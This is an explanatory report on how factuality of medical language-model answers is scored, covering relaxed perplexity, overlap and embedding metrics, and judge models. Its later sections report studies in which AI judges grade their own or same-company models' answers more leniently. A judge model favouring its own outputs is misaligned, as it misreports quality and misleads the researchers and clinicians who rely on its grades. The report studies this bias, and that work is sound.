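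The harness scores ordinary multiple-choice questions in much the same way, taking the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. If CareQA's accuracies came from this procedure, accuracy and perplexity were both calculated from token probabilities, yet their tau was only 0.15. Token probabilities can therefore produce very different rankings, depending on whether the test includes false options and whether the model is given the question.

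### Relaxed perplexity

Arias-Duart and colleagues designed relaxed perplexity for models that reach a correct answer only after some introductory text or reasoning. They start by adding up the chances that the reference statement, or target, appears at each position in the answer:

P(target appears) = P(target at the start) + P(target after 1 token) + … + P(target after n tokens)

To calculate the term for one position, a researcher would have to consider every beginning that the model could write before it:

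P(target after n tokens) = sum over all beginnings of P(beginning) × P(target, given the question and that beginning)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^36 possible beginnings of eight tokens, so the researchers approximate by sampling ten and keeping the five most likely. Keeping ten or sampling a hundred gave similar results. They check only every eighth or sixteenth position, and they assume that the model never finishes its answer before the position they are checking. They consider this assumption safe because they stop each answer at 128 to 256 tokens and models rarely finish sooner.

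The most consequential approximation is to drop P(beginning). A beginning's probability shrinks quickly as it gets longer, so keeping this term would favour models that state the target early and penalise wordier ones. The researchers therefore replace these probabilities with a constant for each length, which they then cancel out. This leaves, for each position, an equally weighted sum of five probabilities, one for each beginning.

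Dropping the weights removes the information about which answer the model is likely to give. Suppose a model has two main ways to begin its answer. It has a 0.60 probability of beginning the first way, after which it gives the correct diagnosis with probability 0.01. It has a 0.02 probability of beginning the second way, after which it gives the correct diagnosis with probability 0.90. With the weights, the correct diagnosis has a probability of 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.024. Without them, the score is 0.01 + 0.90, or 0.91, so a model that would almost always get the diagnosis wrong looks as though it would usually get it right.

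The result is not a probability, since a sum over five beginnings can be as high as 5. The sum over positions wasn't strictly a probability either. It gives the expected number of times the statement appears in an answer, which can exceed 1 because an answer can repeat the statement.

The formula for the final score departs further from the original aim:

relaxed perplexity = exp(−(ln P0 + ln P1 + … + ln Pn) / (n + number of tokens in the target))

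P0 to Pn are the estimates for each position. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying them, so a model scores well only if it has a reasonable value at every position. Suppose there are two positions, and model X has values of 0.9 and 0.0001 while model Y has 0.1 at both. X is far more likely to state the target somewhere, with a sum of 0.90 against 0.20. But Y scores higher, because the product of its values is 0.01 and the product of X's is only 0.00009. A model that reliably gives the diagnosis at one point and then moves on to treatment would therefore score poorly.

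Relaxed perplexity still depends on wording, because it measures the chance of the target's exact tokens and relaxes only their position. Arias-Duart and colleagues nevertheless describe it as having "no regard for the exact formulation". In one of their worked examples, the target for the opioid question is "Opioid withdrawal" instead of the dataset's "Opioid abstinence", a change that would hardly matter if the metric ignored wording. They also recommend rewriting the reference answers in other datasets before using the metric.

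### Does it favour medically trained models?

Arias-Duart and colleagues claim, based on results from MedLFQA, that relaxed perplexity favours medically trained models. They also report a log-probability on MedLFQA for each of the eleven models. Higher is better for log-probability and lower is better for relaxed perplexity. The last column, calculated for this report, is the divisor that would convert the log-probability into the relaxed perplexity.

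| Model | Log-probability (rank) | Relaxed perplexity (rank) | Implied divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B (medical) | −39.3 (9) | 12.3 (1) | 15.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −33.8 (4) | 23.0 (2) | 10.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −34.5 (5) | 27.6 (3) | 10.4 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | −37.0 (7) | 32.4 (4) | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | −33.2 (2) | 44.2 (5) | 8.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | −33.6 (3) | 74.6 (6) | 7.8 |
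| BioMistral-MedMNX (medical) | −33.1 (1) | 81.5 (7) | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −36.0 (6) | 129.1 (8) | 7.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | −37.2 (8) | 133.4 (9) | 7.6 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −44.1 (10) | 198.6 (10) | 8.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −44.5 (11) | 352.4 (11) | 7.6 |

By relaxed perplexity, the three medical models have an average rank of 4, compared with 6.75 for the other eight. This supports the claim only weakly, because three models in a random ranking would average 4 or better about 14% of the time. By log-probability, the advantage almost disappears, with average ranks of 5.7 and 6.1.

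The two scores also rank the three medical models in opposite orders. JSL-MedLlama is first by relaxed perplexity and ninth by log-probability, while BioMistral is seventh by relaxed perplexity and first by log-probability. The scores also disagree on whether each medical model beats its closest general-purpose relative. By relaxed perplexity, JSL-MedLlama and Med42 beat Llama-3.1-8B, but BioMistral loses to Mistral-7B. By log-probability, all three results are reversed. Across all eleven models, the tau between the two scores is only 0.27.

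If the researchers had divided every log-probability by the same number, the two rankings would be identical. JSL-MedLlama's first place depends on the divisor. With BioMistral's divisor, its relaxed perplexity would be about 185 instead of 12.3, and it would rank ninth.

Tokenizers can't account for much of this. The formula's divisor is the number of tokens before the target plus the number in the target. Different tokenizers would change the second number, but JSL-MedLlama, Med42 and Llama-3.1-8B all come from the Llama 3 family, which shares a tokenizer, and their implied divisors still differ (15.6, 10.6 and 7.4). The divisors also don't match the formula if n is the full 128 to 256 tokens that the models could write, because they would then all be above 128.

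One possible explanation is that the models' answers differed in length. If the researchers counted only the positions each model reached before stopping, a model with longer answers would have a larger divisor, and therefore a better relaxed perplexity for the same log-probability.

Even with a constant divisor, the ranking could also depend on whether the researchers average the losses (log-probabilities with the sign reversed, after division) before or after converting them to perplexities. Suppose model X has losses of 2 and 6 on two questions, and model Y has 4.5 on both. X has the better average loss, at 4 against 4.5. But Y has the better average perplexity, at 90 against 205, because X's loss of 6 converts to a perplexity of 403. The published averages are compatible with either explanation. Without the scores for individual questions, JSL-MedLlama's first place is not good evidence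 that it is more factual.

### Which models can researchers score this way?

To calculate any of these scores, researchers need the probabilities of tokens they supply, so an interface that gives probabilities only for tokens the model generates is not enough. UK AISI's guide lists two ways to get the probabilities of supplied tokens through Inspect. One is vLLM, a program for running models whose weights are available, and the other is Amazon's SageMaker hosting service, if it is running vLLM.

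Researchers can therefore score commercial developers' models if the developers release the weights. Among the newer models in the Arabic and Bangla studies, they can score DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-4-E4B, but not GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, which outsiders can use only through an interface the developer controls. Inspect's list covers only what that tool supports, so a developer could conceivably offer more, but that is too uncertain to plan a comparison around.

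Researchers also couldn't estimate a closed model's likelihood of giving the reference answer by asking it the same question many times and counting the matches. Several of the models that Arias-Duart and colleagues tested had word perplexities of around 7 on MedLFQA, which makes the probability of an exact match with a 50-word reference answer about 1 in 10^42. To rank open and closed models together, researchers therefore have to score the answers the models write.

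## What do overlap and embedding scores reward?

The easiest way to score a written answer is to measure how closely it resembles a reference answer. Overlap scores compare the words, and embedding scores compare numerical representations of them. Neither measures whether the answer is true, so a false answer that resembles the reference can score higher than a true one that doesn't.

### Counting shared words

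ROUGE-L starts from the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Other words may come in between. The score then has three versions:

precision = LCS / number of words in the answer

recall = LCS / number of words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the usual choice, and it simplifies to 2 × LCS divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

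Suppose the reference is "Do not give aspirin to children with viral infections". This is standard advice, because aspirin can set off a rare but dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in these children. Two models answer as follows:

| Answer | LCS | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give aspirin to children with viral infections | 7 | 7/7 | 7/9 | 0.875 |
| Aspirin is unsafe for a child who has a virus | 1 | 1/10 | 1/9 | 0.105 |

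The dangerous answer scores more than eight times as high as the correct one because it omits only "do not" from the reference, whereas the correct answer and the reference share only the word "aspirin".

BLEU gives an even more lopsided result. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced it in 2002 for scoring machine translation. It looks at runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words, and for each length calculates a precision, p1 to p4, which is the share of the answer's runs that also occur in the reference. Each run in the reference counts only once, so "the the the the the the the" gets 2 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat", not full marks. With a single reference, the formula is:

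BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 for an answer longer than the reference, and exp(1 − reference length / answer length) otherwise. It is needed because a two-word answer such as "of the" can have perfect precision. Every run of words in "Give aspirin to children with viral infections" occurs in the reference, so all four precisions are 1 and only the penalty lowers the score, to 0.75. The correct answer shares no two-word run with the reference, so it scores 0 unless the software adds a small correction for empty counts.

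ROUGE-1 counts shared single words in any order, so it can also miss errors that come from putting a true sentence in the wrong place. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) planted defects in clinical notes, including one that moved a sentence from the doctor's assessment and plan into the patient's history. A treatment the doctor intends to start could then read as one the patient has already had. In the paper's example, this left ROUGE-1 unchanged to three decimal places. Deleting text at random lowered it by 0.081.

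### Matching words by meaning

Embedding scores are meant to fix the problem with paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR wrongly score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". ROUGE-L makes the same mistake, scoring them 0.44 and 0.25.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity:

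1. A language model such as BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it.
2. For every pairing of a reference token with an answer token, the program calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
3. Each reference token keeps its highest similarity to any answer token, and the average of these is the recall.
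4. Each answer token keeps its highest similarity to any reference token, and the average of these is the precision.

In symbols, for a reference with tokens x and an answer with tokens y:

recall = (1 / number of reference tokens) × sum over x of [max over y of cos(x, y)]

precision = (1 / number of answer tokens) × sum over y of [max over x of cos(x, y)]

F1 combines precision and recall as before. The matching is "greedy", meaning each token pairs with its best match even if another token has already paired with the same one.

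The aspirin answers can be scored with invented similarities, treating each word as one token. Suppose the words the dangerous answer repeats from the reference match at 0.95, while the best match for "do" and "not" is 0.60. Recall is then (7 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.60) / 9, or 0.87, precision is 0.95, and F1 is 0.91. For the correct answer, suppose "aspirin" matches at 0.90 and every other word, in both directions, at 0.75. The correct answer's score then rises from 0.105 to an F1 of 0.77, but the dangerous answer still scores higher because its seven good matches outweigh the two poor ones.

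Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives more weight to rare words. A word's weight is −log of the share of reference answers that contain it. This should help detect errors in unusual drug names. It would probably make the score worse at detecting negation, since "do" and "not" are common and would count for less.

### Negation, doses and names

Models like BERT learn largely by predicting a hidden word from its surroundings, so words that fit the same gap tend to get similar vectors. This helps match "child" with "children". But "5 mg" and "50 mg" also fit the same gap, and so do the names of two blood-pressure drugs when only one is safe for the patient. Overlap scores can also stay high when the dose is wrong, because the error may change only one word. Against the reference "Take one 5 mg tablet by mouth every day", the same sentence with "50 mg" has a ROUGE-L of 0.89.

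Negation is difficult for embeddings because similarity mostly reflects topic, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse. Training on medical text may not fix this. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three embedding models and chose a medical one, but still warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" can score as very similar. It recommends recording negation as a separate category instead of relying on the similarity of free text.

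Several teams have measured the problem by putting errors into radiology reports. When *CTest-Metric* (2026) combined several kinds of error in the same CT report, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02, the least of any metric tested. GREEN and F1-RadGraph, two metrics for radiology reports, fell by 0.61 and 0.40. The comparison somewhat overstates BERTScore's insensitivity, because its values usually lie close together and a difference of 0.02 between two models can be large.

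A better test is whether an error lowers a metric's score more than a harmless change does. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a study of spine MRI reports, found that paraphrasing and reversing a negation each lowered BERTScore by 6.6%. Swapping one part of the anatomy for another lowered it by only 5.3%, while superficial changes to the report's structure caused the largest drop, 11.5%. Paraphrasing lowered BLEU by 14.2%. *ReEvalMed* (2025) likewise found that BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L often penalised harmless rewording in medical reports, though BLEU was somewhat better than the other two at detecting serious errors, especially omissions.

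In *MedMeta* (2026), which is closer to question answering, models wrote the conclusions of medical meta-analyses from either the original studies or versions with negated findings. BERTScore was between 0.835 and 0.855 for conclusions based on the original studies and between 0.840 and 0.845 for those based on the negated versions. Conclusions based on the negated versions scored slightly higher in four of the six model set-ups.

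Buskila gives the example of an ordinary question about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a condition in which benign tumours grow on the bones. The reference answer names the genes EXT1 and EXT2. GPT-4.1-nano named both, but MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small model with medical training, named a different gene, GNAS.

| Score | MedGemma (wrong gene) | GPT-4.1-nano (right genes) |
|---|---|---|
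| Token F1 (shared words in any order) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Judge | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The wrong answer scored higher on both overlap measures because it shared more of the reference's generic phrasing. The decisive word, here the gene's name, can have little effect on an overlap score because it is only a small part of the text. The margins are tiny, and Buskila chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

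### Length and style

Errors like these wouldn't affect a ranking much if they fell on all models equally. Length is more troublesome because some models habitually write more than others. The vaccine question from CareQA-Open, with its two-word reference "Four weeks", shows how much this can matter:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
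| Six weeks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The minimum interval between two attenuated vaccines is four weeks | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| It could be four weeks, six weeks or eight weeks | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The full, correct sentence scores lower than the terse wrong answer, and no higher than an answer that lists three possibilities. A model that explained its reasoning would do worse still. A 33-word answer containing both words of the reference would have an F1 of 0.114, equal to the highest average ROUGE-L that Arias-Duart and colleagues report among twelve models on CareQA-Open. An equally correct answer of 146 words would score 0.027, equal to the lowest average. Not all the references have two words, and the models weren't always right, but differences in length alone could produce a spread as wide as the published one.

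When the reference is long, the advantage shifts from short answers to longer ones, because a short answer can't include enough of the reference to have high recall. F1 therefore tends to favour models whose answers are about as long as the reference.

The most direct evidence about length comes from general question answering. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied methods for predicting when a model's answer is wrong. Testing such a method requires labelling each answer right or wrong, which many researchers do by applying a cut-off to ROUGE-L or BERTScore. The team compared seven labelling metrics across four question sets, four small models and eight prediction methods, and found that the choice of metric changed which prediction method came out best.

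To find out which metrics to trust, they had four people label each of 450 answers. The next table gives each metric's agreement with those people as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column gives the rank correlation between an answer's length and its label.

| Metric and cut-off | Kappa with the four people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 | −0.7 |
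| ROUGE-L F1, 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore, 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.16 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L recall, 1.0 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.0 |
| Judge model | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.0 |

The people agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so the judge was about as close to them as they were to each other. The poor results for ROUGE-L F1 and BERTScore come partly from the cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.5, for instance, ROUGE-L F1 would mark the full sentence about vaccines wrong. A ranking based on average scores has no cut-off, so it avoids this problem, but it still favors short answers.

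This preference affected how the prediction methods ranked, because some of them also depend on length. The simplest counts the tokens in an answer and treats longer answers as more doubtful. It did about as well as far more sophisticated methods when overlap or embedding scores supplied the labels, but came last when judge models supplied them. Santilli and colleagues prove more generally that if a metric's errors are unrelated to what is being compared, they blur the differences but leave the expected order intact, as long as the metric isn't worse than guessing. If the two are related, the order can change.

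Santilli and colleagues ranked prediction methods, not models, and their questions weren't medical, but the reasoning still applies. If a metric penalizes one model's answers for their length on every question, adding more questions won't average out the penalty.

Switching from F1 to recall helps because extra words don't lower recall. But recall is easy to exploit. The answer that lists three possible intervals, for example, has perfect recall. Santilli and colleagues also point out this weakness, which is one reason they prefer judges.

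Style affects scores much as length does. Papineni and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU gives a lower score to a fluent phrase such as "East Asian economy" if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expect this to cancel out over a whole test because several translators with different styles write the references. That is less likely on MedLFQA, where most of the references share GPT-4's style.

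### Small gaps and fragile ranks

Another problem with BERTScore is that most of its values are nearly the same. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues observed a much narrower range in practice, which they suggest is caused by how language models arrange their vectors. Even unrelated sentences can score fairly high.

Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024), in *AfriMed-QA*, ran into this when they tested some 30 models, now old, on questions from medical schools and members of the public across Africa. They concluded that BERTScore was of limited use because all the models' scores lay between 0.86 and 0.89. That is slightly overstated. On the short-answer questions, their table has 24 of 30 models in that range after rounding, with the other six as low as 0.79. But most of the models are very close together, and their order is hard to take seriously:

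| Model | BERTScore, short answers (rank of 30) | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JSL MedLlama 8B | 0.890 (1) | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.883 (2) | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.857 (23) | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.856 (24) | 17.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B rank next to each other by BERTScore, although one answered more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the other fewer than a fifth. Across the 29 models with both scores, tau is 0.07 (calculated here from the published table), so the two rankings are almost unrelated. The multiple-choice questions are different from the short-answer ones, and a model that fails to pick a letter in the right format can still write a sensible paragraph. These differences may explain part of the disagreement between the rankings, but probably not all of it.

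Small gaps between scores make ranks unstable. GPT-4 is ninth in this list, with 0.873, but would be twentieth if its score were 0.01 lower. A slight change in length or phrasing could lower it that much, and so could an unlucky choice of questions in a small test. When Buskila compared five models on 50 questions, the models' BERTScores on one dataset ranged from 0.843 to 0.848, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.01.

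Some software rescales BERTScore to make it easier to read. Zhang and colleagues do this by averaging the BERTScores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then converting each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.80, scores of 0.86 and 0.89 would become 0.30 and 0.45. The gap becomes five times as large, but so does the uncertainty around each score, and the ranking doesn't change.

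A wider range of scores doesn't necessarily make a metric better. Olatunji and colleagues note that ROUGE-Lsum, a version of ROUGE-L for texts of several sentences, gave the models scores from 0.009 to 0.276. It also ranked JSL MedLlama 8B first.

### Where cheap scores are still useful

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU as a quick, inexpensive measure for developers who changed their translation systems every day and couldn't wait weeks for human raters. For that purpose, it only had to match human judgement on average over a large test, and they never meant it to establish the quality of a single sentence. In their experiment, BLEU ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as the human judges did. The order stayed the same when they used only one reference for each sentence, chosen at random from four, although they advise against taking all the references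 from one translator.

Comparing a text with a reference works better for translation than for medical answers. The original text largely determines what a translation should say, so a good translation differs from the reference mainly in wording, but two good answers to a patient may contain different facts.

Questions with one short answer are closer to translation in this respect, and simple scores can do reasonably well on them. *From Small to Large* compared its judge's verdicts on free-text examination answers with two such scores. Answers the judge marked correct contained 71% of the reference's words on average, against 21% for those it marked incorrect. Their average embedding similarity to the reference was 0.70, against 0.28. These results show agreement with a judge that used the same references, not with clinicians, and averages can hide many individual mistakes. But the gaps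 between correct and incorrect answers are far larger than those between models in AfriMed-QA.

The other advantage is repeatability. The same software with the same settings gives the same text the same score every time, at almost no cost, so a developer can run it on thousands of answers after each update. A sudden drop in ROUGE-L shows that the answers overlap less with the references, but someone still has to read a sample to see whether the answers have become wrong or only longer.

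## What does a judge model add, and what does it distort?

Unlike an overlap score, a judge model can respond to what an answer means, but its grades depend on which model is used and what instructions researchers give it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used judges for medical tasks. OpenAI's models were the most common judges, and nearly all the studies used specially written instructions to control the grading.

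### How a judge produces a grade

At a minimum, the judge receives a question, an answer, and instructions on what to assess and how to report the result. Researchers often add a reference answer, a clinical guideline or a patient's record. The judge mostly compares two texts when it has a reference, but otherwise it relies on medical knowledge from its training, so it may approve mistakes that it would make itself.

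The simplest grade is a number. Buskila's judge, the open model gpt-oss:20b, compares each answer with the reference and scores it from 0 to 1 for factual correctness and clinical safety. The judges in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* instead mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain.

When a judge model grades answers in whole numbers, many answers tie. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, G-Eval, that reduces ties by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a grade of 3, 0.7 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5, the answer scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 5, or 3.9, instead of 4.

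A judge can also choose the better of two answers, but its choice may depend on which one comes first. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge picked different winners. Pairwise choices are enough to rank models, but they don't show whether the better answer is good enough for a patient.

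### Weighted criteria

A rubric replaces the overall grade with a list of criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Each criterion carries a weight, which the judge doesn't see, and some weights are negative because they penalise harmful or unwanted content. The score for one answer is:

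score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a patient has missed four days of Saxenda, the weight-loss drug, and asks how to restart. The next table shows an invented rubric and a judge's verdicts on two models' answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call a healthcare provider before restarting | +7 | met | met |
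| Warns against taking an extra or larger dose | +5 | met | met |
| Explains that stomach side effects may return after a gap | +4 | not met | met |
| Suggests a way to remember the injection | +2 | not met | met |
| Asks about other medicines | +2 | not met | not met |
| Predicts that the patient will restart on their full previous dose | −8 | not met | met |

Model X scores 12/20, or 0.60. Model Y scores (18 − 8)/20, or 0.50, so X ranks first. But another physician might set the penalty at −4, because Y also tells the patient to call before doing anything. Y would then score 14/20, or 0.70, and rank first. Y would also rank first if every criterion counted equally, by 0.60 to 0.40. The judge's verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the ranking would depend on the weights even if the judge made no mistakes.

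A score can also fall below zero. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to turn a short account of a child's ear infection into a standard clinical note. The model added possible examination findings that the account didn't mention, such as a bulging eardrum, and its note scored −0.25. After further training, it kept to the reported facts and scored 0.82.

### Why a judge can catch what overlap misses

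In one example from the German study's marking instructions, the reference answer is "vitamin K" and the judge should accept "phylloquinone", a chemical name for the same vitamin. In another, the reference answer is the blood group "O negative" and the judge should reject "O", because the missing word matters. ROUGE-L would rank these answers in the wrong order, giving "phylloquinone" 0 and "O" 0.67. A judge can get both right if it has learned the synonym from medical text and follows the instruction about missing details.

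A judge model handles negation more easily than BERTScore does. BERTScore averages over separate token matches, so a missing "not" barely lowers the score. A judge processes the candidate and reference answers together, and its verdict doesn't have to be an average over words, so a single "not" can change it from correct to incorrect.

Judge models seem to catch clear contradictions. Genovese and colleagues describe a test in which researchers wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the scientific consensus. Five open models, acting as judges, flagged almost all of them. The one failure involved a subtle error about Kyasanur Forest disease, a viral infection spread by ticks. The same models were much less reliable at detecting omissions.

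### Several qualities in one score

A judge's score often covers more than factuality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* calculates an overall score by averaging five grades, each out of 5, for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. An answer with a serious error that gets 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else would score 4.4 overall. An answer with no errors and no sources might get 5 for accuracy, 4 each for usefulness and completeness, 2 for ease of checking and 1 for sources, for an overall score of 3.2, so a ranking by overall score would put the answer with the error first.

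Researchers may deliberately score qualities other than factual accuracy. One criterion in *Health-SCORE* rewards headings, bullet points and bold type in clinical notes, which can make the notes easier to use. But labeling the total score "factuality" is misleading, because the total also reflects presentation.

Style can also affect a grade even when the judge's instructions don't mention it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites an experiment in which long answers still got high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A detailed rubric may limit this effect. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers did not score higher when judges had to grade against one.

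### Judges and models from the same company

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested whether models look safer when the judge comes from the same company. The study took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50. An acceptable reply had to acknowledge the missing information, express appropriate uncertainty or ask a clarifying question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. The table shows the share that each judge accepted.

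| Model that replied | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude as judge | Grok as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

All four judges put Claude first. GPT-5.5 came second when it judged its own replies but last when Gemini was the judge. These two rankings agree on four of the six pairs of models, for a tau of 0.33.

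The GPT-5.5 judge accepted 16 percentage points more of its own model's replies than the other judges did on average. It was also more lenient in general, accepting about 5 points more of the other models' replies, which leaves a same-company effect of about 11 points. The effect was 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude. Across all four judges, it was statistically significant (p = 0.04, the lowest value the test could give with four judges). For GPT-5.5 alone, 50 replies were too few to rule out chance.

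The change in ranking is small, because GPT-5.5 placed second by a single reply, with 43 accepted against Grok's 42. When Afrasyab combined all four judges, GPT-5.5 came third, and the order stayed the same after removing any one judge. GPT-5.5's rank was therefore unstable only when a single model did all the judging.

Afrasyab and two independent clinicians also graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The two clinicians accepted 52% and 70% of these replies, and the judges accepted 66% to 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the replies that all four judges accepted. The clinicians may have differed because one wanted the model to ask questions before advising and the other accepted conditional advice. The sample had only 12 or 13 replies per model, too few to show whether clinicians would rank the models differently.

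The deletions cut off many messages in the middle of a word and left some questions answerable, so the replies weren't always a fair test of caution. Judges also aren't always more lenient than experts. In one of the three languages that *HealMed* checked, its judge scored clinical appropriateness 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than medical experts did.

### How widespread is self-preference?

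*The Judge Is Not Impartial* provides much stronger evidence that judges favour their own answers. Each of the study's eight models, which came from four companies, ranked all eight answers to each of the 620 questions without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank that an answer received from its own model with its average rank from the other seven:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model's own judge

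If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the difference is 2. Because this compares judgements of the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good answers. The average difference was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The bias appeared with and without the five-part rubric. Revealing the authors' names reduced it by 0.09 places.

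If researchers averaged the ranks from all eight judges, a model's own judge would account for one-eighth of its average rank. An advantage of 1.22 places would then shrink to about 0.15, which could still change the order of two closely matched models.

Pombal and colleagues studied the same problem on HealthBench, where the criteria are more specific. They had no correct verdicts to compare with, so they used the majority verdict of five judges. When the majority decided an answer failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 54% more likely to pass the answer if GPT-5 had written it than if an unrelated model had. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. It affected negative criteria more than positive ones, and criteria about communication more than those about accuracy.

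Self-preference isn't universal, though. Five of the twelve judges in that comparison were harder on their own answers than on those from unrelated models. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* also found no self-preference when two models from different companies graded each other's answers and their own against a rubric. It tested only one model from each company, so it can't rule out the effect in other models.

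### What a second judge can confirm

The conclusions of *Health-SCORE*, which first appeared in January 2026, held when Yang and colleagues changed the judge. They condensed many of HealthBench's criteria into 29 general ones, then had GPT-5 answer questions with and without the relevant ones in its prompt. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and then o3, another OpenAI model, graded the same answers.

| Quality | Gain according to GPT-4.1 | Gain according to o3 |
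|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Awareness of context | 27.2 points | 26.7 points |
| Following instructions | 3.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Completeness | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Communication | 11.0 points | 12.1 points |

The two judges agree closely, so the gains don't depend on a quirk of GPT-4.1. The separate scores also show, as an overall score would not, that most of the improvement was in awareness of context, such as recognising missing information, and relatively little was in accuracy.

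These results are consistent with Afrasyab's. OpenAI made the two judges and the model they graded, so switching judges couldn't reveal a preference for OpenAI's models. Such a preference would also matter less here, because GPT-5 wrote both sets of answers. Any advantage for its style would raise both scores and mostly disappear from the difference between them. Afrasyab compared models from different companies, so a judge's preference could raise one model's score and not another's.

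### When agreement covers the wrong thing

A judge model can agree well with people overall and still judge factuality poorly. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about official UK public-health guidance, which the models could search before answering. GPT-OSS-120B judged each answer on four criteria, and two human experts independently marked a sample of 100 answers. The table shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa.

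| Criterion | Between the two experts | Judge and first expert | Judge and second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Here a faithful answer adds nothing to the guidance, while a factually consistent one reports the guidance accurately and preserves its meaning. The judge was about as good as a person at spotting additions, but it agreed with the experts on accuracy barely more than would be expected by chance. This weakness is easy to miss in the judge's overall agreement of 0.55 with the second expert, because the two experts agreed with each other at almost the same level.

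Kappa can be low partly because errors are rare. Suppose an expert and the judge each fail 5 of 100 answers, but only one answer is failed by both. They agree on 92 answers, yet kappa is only 0.16, because two graders who each failed 5 would agree on about 90 by chance. The low kappa is still informative, since the judge missed four of the five errors the expert found. Rarity also can't fully explain Feldman and colleagues' result, because the two experts reached a kappa of 0.46 on the same answers. The team treated the judge's factual-consistency scores as only a rough indication and based its main comparisons on faithfulness and completeness.

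### Judges that never abstain

Agreement on correctness was better in the German study, which introduced the MedQADE dataset. Ten physicians and nine judge models marked answers to questions that each had one missing term. On the 200 questions that all the physicians marked, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with their majority verdict. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the majority of their colleagues, so the judge agreed with the consensus nearly as well as a typical physician did.

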